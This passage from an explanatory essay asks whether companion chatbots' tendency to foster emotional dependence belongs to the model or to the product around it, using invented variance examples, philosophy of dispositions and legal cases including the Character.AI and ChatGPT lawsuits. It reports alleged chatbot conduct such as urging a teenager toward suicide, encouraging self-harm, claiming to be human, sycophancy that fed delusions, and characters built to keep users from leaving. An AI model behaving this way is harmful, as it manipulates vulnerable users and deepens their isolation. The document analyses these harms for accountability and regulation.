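The invented scores show how misleading this can be. Suppose every chatbot on the market has the warm manner and half of them have memory. Users then score 14 without memory and 23 with it. Leaving aside other differences between people, memory explains all of the variation, and warmth explains none because every chatbot has it. Yet switching every chatbot to the plain manner would lower the average score from 18.5 to 10.5, while removing memory from all of them would lower it only to 14.

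Lewontin also pointed out that removing a difference can increase variation. If the four versions had equal numbers of users, their scores would be 10, 11, 14 and 23, with a standard deviation of about 5.1. If every version then got memory, the scores would be 11 and 23, with a standard deviation of 6. Users' dependence would vary more because manner has a larger effect when the chatbot has memory.

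Lewontin wanted to replace shares with what geneticists call a norm of reaction, a record of the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. In his example, earlier researchers had measured how well fruit fly larvae with different versions of a chromosome survived at three temperatures. A few versions did badly at every temperature, but most did well at some and badly at others, and the rankings changed from one temperature to another. The equivalent for chatbots is *D*(*m*, *p*) from the first section, calculated for many models in many products.

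Lewontin made an exception for effects that simply add up. Each cause then makes the same difference whatever the others are, and the shares hold everywhere. In the example, the version with both features would have to score 15. Chai's test of a new model and reply selection came close to this pattern, at least for conversation length. Lewontin warned against generalising from such results. A joint effect that is small in the range studied may be large outside it, for example in an app whose memory goes back five years.

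Other philosophers and biologists have refined the argument, but they have not shown how to divide an effect into shares. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, accepts that it makes no sense to credit either genes or environment in a single case, but allows that one of them may be responsible for more of the variation across a population. He considers analysis of variance a poor tool for measuring even that. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples blur effects with measurable factors, and so hide how hard it is to get from one to the other. Similarly, finding that one app's users are more dependent than another's does not by itself show which instruction or stored fact made them so.

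### Tendencies that depend on surroundings

Philosophers use the term "disposition" for a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, even if those conditions never arise. A glass, for example, is fragile even while it sits on a shelf. Many philosophers have assumed that a disposition depends only on the thing itself, so that a perfect copy of the glass must be equally fragile.

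Jennifer McKitrick argued in 2003 that some dispositions are extrinsic, meaning that a thing can have one while a perfect duplicate lacks it. For example, a key has the power to open a particular door, but it loses that power if someone replaces the lock, even though the key itself hasn't changed. *Against Extrinsic Dispositions* disputes this and prefers a simpler definition, on which a disposition is a truth about how an object would interact with another object under a certain condition. One might then say that the key lost nothing, since it would still turn a lock of the old shape.

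Weights are easy to duplicate, so the test for an extrinsic disposition can be carried out on chatbots. One copy of a model could run in a companion app and an identical copy in a translation tool. If people become dependent on the companion but not on the translator, then the weights' disposition to make people dependent is extrinsic, like the key's power to open the door. Either copy would still answer a lonely message warmly if the software gave it the same text. A laboratory can test for that warm answer without any users, whereas testing for dependence takes people, a product and time.

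In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis imagines a coloured disc that would give him a sensation of yellow if he came near it. One could say that the disc is disposed to affect him, that he is disposed to respond to the disc, or that the pair is disposed to respond to their coming together. Lewis thought that in simple cases the choice among these descriptions doesn't matter. He saw a problem only when the meeting itself would change one or both of them.

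Long use of a chatbot changes both the chatbot and the user. The model's weights stay the same, but the store of memories grows, and the user gets used to the chatbot's voice and perhaps loses touch with other people. The disposition of the chatbot and user together changes over time, so a test of their first encounter cannot establish what it will be later.

### What a model tends to do and what it can do

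Even if fostering dependence is an extrinsic trait, some models may show it in many more settings than others. Almost any capable model could write a clingy goodbye if instructed to, so we learn little about a model when it does. Kempermann and colleagues describe the usual distinction in safety testing between capabilities (what a model can do) and propensities (how it tends to behave).

Much testing is designed to find capabilities. *AI as systems not just models* points out that the score a developer reports for a model is roughly the score of the best system anyone could build on it:

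*φ*(*m*) ≈ max *φ*(*s*), over all systems *s* built on model *m*

where *φ* is the score. This is sensible for a dangerous skill such as hacking, because an attacker will look for the best system. For dependence, the maximum would be high for nearly every good model, and a test that reported it would not tell them apart.

Another invented table shows what such a test would hide. A score of 10 is what users would have without any chatbot.

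| Product | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chat window | 17 | 10 | 10 |
| Homework helper | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| Companion app with a friendly character | 24 | 13 | 25 |
| Character instructed to stop users leaving | 30 | 30 | 30 |

All three models have the same maximum effect on dependence. Model A raises dependence in every product, including those never meant to form a relationship with the user, so the effect can reasonably be called a trait of the model. Model B raises it strongly only when instructed to keep users from leaving, so the instructions deserve most of the attention. Model C has no effect in a plain chat window but a large one in an ordinary companion app, so its developer could test it alone, find no problem and sell it to a companion company.

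Whether model C fosters dependence "under ordinary settings" therefore depends on which settings are ordinary for it. Its users' average score is 11.5 if 10% of them are in companion apps and the rest use the plain chat window, but 17.5 if half are in companion apps, even though the weights are the same. A developer that trains a model specially for companion apps can't reasonably call those apps an unusual setting. For a general model, it is fair to report the scores separately for each kind of product and update them as people's use changes.

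Nobody has published such a table for dependence. The closest evidence comes from Kirk and colleagues and from Meta's researchers, who compared models' replies and found that models differ in their default warmth and in how much more they agree with users when given a user profile. It is still unknown whether those differences lead to different levels of dependence.

### Whether anyone remains answerable

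Someone worried about accountability could object that attributing dependence to the whole system makes it easy for the companies to avoid blame. The model's developer can blame the character, the app company can blame the model, and the character's author can point out that the user was already lonely. In the first invented example, the maker of the warm model can truthfully say that warmth alone adds only 4 points, and the maker of the memory can say that memory alone adds only 1, which leaves 8 points that nobody takes responsibility for.

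Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this. They suggest that people cling to the idea that safety is a model property partly because it would make accountability simple, since companies would be liable only when a model's guarantees failed. Without that idea, they write, the question of responsibility for misuse becomes "extremely messy".

But the two makers' excuses are about products that don't exist. The user's chatbot has both features, and removing warmth from it would lower dependence by 12 points, while removing memory would lower it by 9. Each maker could undo most of the 13-point rise alone. When an effect depends on several parts, more people can reduce it. Lewontin likewise wanted to know causes in order to plan changes, and for that he needed the outcomes of different combinations rather than a division of credit.

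So one can ask which change would reduce the effect, in which products, and with what drawbacks. Suppose ten apps of equal size use the same warm model and only two of them have memory. Retraining the model to be plainer would lower scores by 12 points in those two apps and by 4 in the other eight, an average of 5.6, but it would make all ten chatbots less pleasant to talk to. Removing memory from the two apps would lower the average by only 1.8 points, but it would reduce the highest scores from 23 to 14 without changing the other eight apps. If a line in the system prompt could make the model plainer in just the two apps with memory, their scores would fall to 11, and users could keep the memories they find useful.

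After that, also removing memory would gain only 1 point and might not be worth the loss. The value of each remedy depends on what others have already done, so regulators would have to recalculate it as products change.

Narayanan and Kapoor mention the principle of the least cost avoider, which places responsibility on whoever can prevent a harm at the lowest cost. The principle fits this way of reasoning, but applying it mechanically can give unfair results, because knowing where a change is easiest doesn't establish who ought to make it or pay for it. For example, the easiest remedy might be for users to turn off their own notifications, but few people would blame a teenager who left them on.

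A company also has a reason not to collect the figures that this approach needs. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a similar problem with tests for misuse, where a developer that proves its model useful to hackers, and has no way to stop them, must then admit that it is releasing the model knowingly. With dependence, the company could often make a change but might lose users by doing so. If it finds that a plainer manner would lower its users' dependence by 12 points, it has to adopt that manner or explain why it did not. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that outsiders with better incentives lead the testing for misuse, and the case for having outsiders lead the testing for dependence is at least as good.

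## Who is held to account: the Character.AI lawsuits and companion chatbot laws

An American court can hold a company liable without working out its exact share of a harm, but the person suing must show that the company did something wrong that contributed to it. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* was one of the first companion-app cases to raise these questions. Megan Garcia filed it in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She sued Character.AI's maker, its two founders, Google and Google's parent company, Alphabet.

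### Garcia's allegations

The main ruling in the case is *Order* (2025), issued that May by the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. The defendants had asked the court to dismiss the lawsuit, and a court deciding such a request must assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true. The case later settled, so the allegations were never tested at trial.

According to the complaint, Setzer began using Character.AI in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters based on *Game of Thrones*. Within months he was spending more time alone in his room and had left his school basketball team. He wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one of the characters, and that he and the character both became depressed when they were apart. His parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 they took away his phone.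 Five days later he found the phone and told the character he could come home to it. The character urged him to come, and he died soon afterward.

If accurate, this account describes emotional dependence. It doesn't show which part of the product was responsible, and the complaint blamed many parts. The characters wrote hesitations such as "Uhm", and many insisted that they were real people. The interface showed moving dots, as if someone were typing. The company didn't check users' ages, and until the summer of 2024 app stores rated the app as suitable for 12-year-olds. Users couldn't exclude indecent content. Garcia also alleged that the company used her son's data to hold his attention. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025) added the chatbots' memory, which she described as a psychiatric profile of a child.

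### Defects in the app and ideas expressed in it

Garcia relied partly on strict product liability, under which the maker of a defective product has to pay for the harm it causes even if the maker was careful. This rule covers products, not services, and courts generally refuse to treat words or ideas as products. Earlier courts had therefore rejected claims that a video game inspired a stabbing and that *Dungeons & Dragons* books led to a death. But a Florida court had accepted that the Lyft app was a product in a suit by a man who alleged that it had distracted the driver who hit him. He objected to how the app worked rather than to any idea it expressed.

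The court applied the same distinction to Character.AI, holding that the app is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, but not so far as they arise from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects it listed included the missing age check, the lack of a way to report problems, the characters' human mannerisms and the inability to exclude indecent content. The court reasoned that conversations may have hurt Setzer, but that the alleged defects made those conversations possible.

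That last step is broad, because almost anything a character writes depends on how the company designed the app. The distinction is also harder to apply to a chatbot than to Lyft. An age check is clearly design and a particular opinion about love is clearly expression, but the "Uhm" is both, since the company allegedly programmed the characters to hesitate and users encounter the hesitation as words. A warm manner is also both, and it is the feature with the best experimental evidence of an effect on attachment. A court that treated it as expression would therefore exclude the strongest evidence available to a plaintiff like Garcia.

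The court also let most of the other claims proceed, including negligence and failure to warn. It allowed the negligence claim because the defendants had allegedly released an app with foreseeable risks that they could control. The court dismissed the claim that they had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, partly because their alleged conduct was directed at Setzer, not his mother.

### The free-speech defence

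The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment blocked the whole lawsuit because Character.AI's output is speech that its users have a right to receive. The court agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, much as an earlier court had let a beer seller challenge an age limit on behalf of its customers.

The court was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbots' output is speech. The defendants had compared the chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media, but the court found that they had not explained why words strung together by a language model communicate anyone's ideas. It cited an opinion by Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had asked whether a human being still makes an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to AI. The court did not rule that the output isn't speech, and the defendants could have raised the argument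 again later with more evidence.

Under this reasoning, proof that people at a company chose a character's warmth would help the company show that the warmth is protected expression. But it would also help a plaintiff who claims that the company built in the warmth on purpose.

### When the supplier of a component is liable

The complaint tied Google closely to Character.AI, although Google did not run the app. The founders had developed a language model called LaMDA at Google, but Google refused to release it, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left in 2021 to start Character.AI. Google later supplied the company with computing power, and in 2024 it paid $2.7 billion in a deal that included a licence to the technology and brought the founders back.

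Under Florida law, a company that supplies a component can be liable for harm from the finished product if the component was itself defective and caused the harm, or if the company participated substantially in integrating the component into a product that became defective as a result. In an earlier case, a company had designed seats with the car maker Saturn, and the court found that this collaboration alone was not substantial participation.

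The court found that Google could be liable as the maker of a component if Garcia's allegations were true. She alleged that Character.AI's founders first built the underlying model at Google, that Google contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and that the app could not have existed without Google's specialised computing services. The alleged defect was the humanlike character of the model itself. Her claim would have failed if she had alleged only that Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had published.

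The court also let Garcia argue that Google had aided Character.AI's wrongdoing. That claim requires actual knowledge, and Garcia pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of its models. It also requires substantial help, and on that point the court contrasted Google's services, which were allegedly tailored to Character.AI's specific needs, with the accounts that Twitter offers to everyone.

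A laboratory that sells every customer the same access to a model therefore has a better defence than one that adapts the model for a companion app. This could discourage laboratories from helping app companies make their characters safer, since that also means taking part in integrating the model into the app.

Both companies disputed the allegations. Google said it was "entirely separate" from Character.AI and had not created any component of the app, Futurism reported. Character.AI said that the court had not yet ruled on all its arguments and that it would keep defending the case.

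### The settlements and Kentucky's lawsuit

The defence ended in January 2026, after Character.AI, its founders and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Dawn reported that the lawsuits came from Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, and that the companies did not disclose the terms. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) described the agreement as one "in principle". The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

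No court therefore decided whether Character.AI was defective, whether Google had supplied a component or whether the app caused Setzer's death. A trial might have produced records that researchers lack, such as the company's instructions to its characters and its experiments on users. The May 2025 order remains influential, and Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for lawyers, treats it as extending the reasoning of the social media cases to chatbots. But it is one trial court's ruling on untested allegations, and other courts don't have to follow it.

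By the time of the settlements, Character.AI had stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats. The company told the Kentucky Lantern that this went "much further than the law requires", as quoted in WKMS's *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026). The ban changed who could use the product without changing adults' chats. It could protect teenagers even if nobody finds out which part of the app was harmful, provided the company can tell which users are under 18.

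Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued the company the day after the settlement filing. He relied mainly on consumer and data protection law, and asked for $2,000 per violation and an order against deceptive or unfair practices. He filed an unredacted version of the complaint on 7 October 2026. It describes chatbots that insulted users' looks and encouraged them to starve or injure themselves, according to The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges*. The state calls the products defective and alleges that the company put engagement above children's wellbeing.

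It is unclear whether ordinary use, a provocative character or deliberate testing produced these chats. They are also evidence of cruelty more than of dependence. Kentucky's separate allegation that the app encourages isolation is closer to dependence, but it has not been proved. Character.AI said it had invested heavily in safety and was disappointed that Coleman had chosen to sue after months of talks. Google again said it had played no role in developing the products.

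### Lawsuits over ChatGPT

OpenAI, which faces similar claims, makes both the model and the app, so the question of who supplied which part mostly does not arise. A court in San Francisco coordinated twelve such cases in early 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) summarises the eight in the original request. Five concern deaths, and two of the people who died were minors.

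The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT has a "sycophantic design" that reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts. OpenAI has called ChatGPT a "software based service" in these proceedings. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) points out that this label could decide the product liability claims if the court accepts it. OpenAI similarly argued that ChatGPT isn't a product at all in a Florida federal court, where survivors and families sued over a mass shooting (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). The Florida plaintiffs amended their complaints, and in late November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

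In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg ruled against OpenAI, but only on procedure, in a case about a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had fed his delusions. Her estate had sued in state court and his in federal court, and OpenAI argued that the second lawsuit should not go ahead. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Seeborg disagreed, reasoning that whether the model encouraged harm to others in a way that caused her death is a different question from whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused his. Each harm therefore needs its own proof of cause, even when the model and the conversations are the same.

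Eight states filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026. They allege that it misled people about ChatGPT's safety and designed the chatbot to be agreeable and engaging so that users would trust it, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Arizona's attorney general blames both the product and the model. In a statement quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026), she accuses OpenAI of using "manipulative design tactics" to maximise compulsive use and of building in a "trained tendency toward agreement". Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Courts have apparently not yet ruled on the substance of these claims.

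### New York and California: duties for whoever runs the chatbot

Lawsuits assign responsibility after someone has been hurt. New York and California have also passed laws that give companies duties in advance, and the two states describe the product differently.

New York's law took effect in November 2025. It covers AI systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the interaction, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Because the definition joins these with "and", a company could argue that a companion without memory falls outside the law, even if it sounds devoted to the user. In the month-long British trial, a warm manner had a clear effect on attachment, while memory had little. A definition doesn't have to identify the cause of the harm as long as it identifies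 the right products, but this one gives companies a reason to remove memory, which may matter less than the features they keep.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that give humanlike responses and are capable of meeting a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across many interactions. The definition does not depend on stored memory or on how the company advertises the chatbot, so it could cover a general assistant that people confide in. The law exempts customer service bots and some others.

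Both laws place the duties on the operator, which in California is whoever makes the chatbot platform available to users in the state. A laboratory that only supplies the model has no duties under either law. OpenAI has these duties if ChatGPT meets the definition, because it runs ChatGPT. An app company has them even if it trained no part of its model.

The duties are modest. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, in many cases, tell people that they are talking to a machine. New York requires this reminder at least every three hours in a continuing conversation. California requires a similar reminder for users the operator knows to be minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. Neither law forbids operators to foster dependence. An early version of SB 243 would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of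 encouraging more use, but legislators removed that clause before the bill passed.

Enforcement also differs. New York's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day from an operator that breaks the law. In California, people injured by a violation can sue and claim at least $1,000 per violation. They would still have to link their injury to a breach of the law, such as a missing reminder.

### The EU's separate rules for models and systems

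The EU's AI Act comes closer to distinguishing the model from the product. Its preamble describes a general-purpose model as a component that becomes an AI system only when others, such as a user interface, are added. Companies that supply these models must document them and give the companies that build on them enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limits. Suppliers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce large-scale risks.

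Other duties apply to the finished system. Its provider must make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. The Act also bans systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques, or exploit weaknesses such as age or disability, in ways that distort people's behaviour and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A companion chatbot that begs a lonely user to stay might be banned under this rule. A regulator would have to prove both the distortion and the harm, which is difficult when the reply was kind and the harm took months to develop.

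An app company that retrains someone else's model can have duties under the rules for systems but not under those for models, even if its training made the model clingy. European Commission guidelines suggest that the company becomes the provider of a new model only if the retraining uses roughly a third or more of the computing power that went into the original. Training a model on users' upvotes takes far less.

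### What regulators examined at Replika

No regulator has yet made a finding about emotional dependence on Replika. Italy's data protection authority, whose 2023 order came just before the app's sudden change, fined Replika's maker €5 million in 2025. It found that the company had no valid legal basis for processing users' data, explained its practices poorly and did not check ages properly. The fine concerns data handling and sign-up, not what the app's companions wrote. The authority opened a separate inquiry into how the company had trained its model.

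In January 2025, three advocacy groups asked the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Replika. One of them, the Tech Justice Law Project, had also helped bring Garcia's lawsuit. Their complaint was mostly about the app's marketing and design. They alleged that Replika made unsupported claims about health benefits, had companions send intimate messages early on, and offered paid upgrades at emotional moments. These are critics' accusations, and the company's sales choices could have had these effects with almost any competent model.

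The FTC's own inquiry, which began in September 2025, was broader but did not include Replika. It ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they make money from engagement, turn users' messages into replies, approve characters and test for harm. The Commission used its power to study an industry without accusing any company of wrongdoing. If the answers became public, they could show which parts of its product each company controls and what it knew about their effects.

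### Dependence as a product defect

Dependence would be the harm, and the defect would be a feature that causes it. American courts use several tests for a defective design. Under one, a design is defective if the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under another, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost.

For the second test, a plaintiff could cite the colder chatbots in the British study or the plain goodbyes of the wellness app Flourish. But people felt less understood by the colder chatbots, and a jury might reasonably consider that a real drawback in a product meant to provide company.

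A jury accepted this kind of claim in a social media case, finding Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a minor. In June 2026 a California judge let the verdict stand, citing substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the minor regardless of its content. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that Meta expects an appeal court to overturn the ruling, and warns that language models may lead courts to different conclusions. One possible reason is that Instagram's scrolling feed can be separated from the posts other people put in it, whereas in a chatbot the same model supplies both the design and the content.

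Some critics doubt that the problem is a defect of any particular product. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, argues that telling people what they want to hear is "currently inherent" in generative models, which would make it hard for a plaintiff to show that a safer alternative existed. But models differ greatly in how often they agree when they shouldn't, so this is at most a common tendency, and developers can reduce it.

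Proving cause is a more serious obstacle. In the British trial, the worrying pattern of liking the chatbot less but feeling sadder when conversations ended was about 4.3 percentage points more common with a warm chatbot. Suppose that 250 of every 1,000 people with a warm chatbot showed this pattern, and that 207 would have shown it with a cold one too. For any one of the 250, the warmth more likely than not made no difference.

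Plaintiffs in American civil cases usually have to show that their claims are more likely true than not, so an individual could lose even if the company's design had affected thousands of people. Besides statistics, a diary, the transcripts or a change that followed a particular update could strengthen an individual claim. A state that sues over deceptive or unfair practices doesn't usually have to prove what made one particular person ill, so evidence about averages is more useful to Kentucky than it would have been to Garcia.

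A new European directive on product liability makes this easier for individuals. It applies to products sold after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and counts medically recognised psychological harm as damage. It also lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true.

Companies can also answer that adults choose to use a companion and may find it worth the risk. This is a good reason not to treat affection or heavy use as an injury. The argument is weaker for children and for people who say they could no longer stop. The Florida court noted that a person who already knows a product's risks generally can't win a claim for failure to warn. The reminders that New York and California require may therefore help companies in court, even though people on Reddit grieved for companions they knew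 were artificial.

The speech objection limits which remedies are practical. A rule against a chatbot saying it misses someone regulates words, which courts may come to protect. Rules about age checks, stored data or the timing of notifications are easier to defend. Legislators who want to avoid a constitutional challenge therefore have a reason to regulate the parts of the product around the model, even though the best evidence so far concerns how the chatbot talks.

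### Three parties and one dependent user

Suppose an AI lab supplies a model, a small company uses it to build a companion app, and a user of the app creates a jealous boyfriend character that thousands of other people talk to. One of them becomes dependent and sues. The app company is the most likely to be liable. It sells the finished product, and the maker of a finished product is generally liable for its components too. It also chose the app's memory, notifications and age check, and it is the operator under both state laws.

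The laboratory's liability depends on how the model behaves in other products and on how much help the laboratory gave. Under the approach in Garcia's case, which parties are held liable would depend on the evidence.

| What the evidence shows | Who would probably be liable |
|---|---|
| The model clings to users in most apps, whatever its instructions | The laboratory for a defective component, and the app company |
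| The model clings only in this app, and the laboratory helped to adapt it | The app company, and the laboratory if its part was substantial |
| The model clings only in this app, and the laboratory sold standard access | The app company |
| The clinging stops when someone rewrites the character | The app company, if it should have screened or stopped promoting the character |
| The replies are harmless, but notifications keep bringing the user back | The app company |

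The evidence may fit several rows at once. The claim can still succeed, because a court can usually hold two companies liable for a harm to which both contributed. The companies can then dispute how much each should pay, though their contract may already settle this.

The character's author would rarely be liable. Strict liability applies to businesses that sell products, and the EU's AI Act exempts people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes. The author's description of the character is also plainly human speech. An author who set out to hurt a particular person would more likely be liable.

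The app company might still blame the character's author, and in the United States it could try to use Section 230, a law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. But the author wrote only a description, and the company's software generated the replies. Garcia's complaint anticipated this argument, alleging that users' instructions can guide a character but that the model may not follow them (Miller and Lennett, 2024, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide*). The Florida court, taking the allegations as true, accepted that custom characters rely mainly on the company's programming and training data. The October 2026 test of three Character.AI characters is consistent with this for one behaviour, because a bully and a therapist displaced human connection about equally often.

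### When the app company runs out of money

People who win compensation may not receive it if the company can't pay. Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. The company had about 12 million active users but was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. It hoped to resolve all the claims against it together in bankruptcy, including those from states, foreign regulators and families, according to Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy*.

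Character.AI announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that a new firm, Smirks and Pangs, had won its brand, apps and AI models. Disney won a permanent licence to some of the technology for $20 million. Disney had already hired 66 of the company's 86 employees, according to Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda*, a Swedish report. Officials from 41 states objected that the hiring had put off other bidders. The judge let the sale process continue but did not approve the protection from legal claims that Disney and the former employees had negotiated, so a court can still examine that protection separately.

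This makes the rules on component suppliers more important to plaintiffs. If the app company can't pay, a wealthy supplier such as Google may be the only defendant worth suing, and the plaintiff then has to prove that the supplier did more than sell an ordinary service.

The bankruptcy also affects the evidence. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that the sale, which still needed a judge's approval in early December, excludes the accounts and data of users under 18. State attorneys general had opposed any sale of children's chat records, and keeping them from a new owner protects the children's privacy. But these records could show what a character wrote to a child and which version of the model wrote it, so someone will have to preserve them for the remaining cases.
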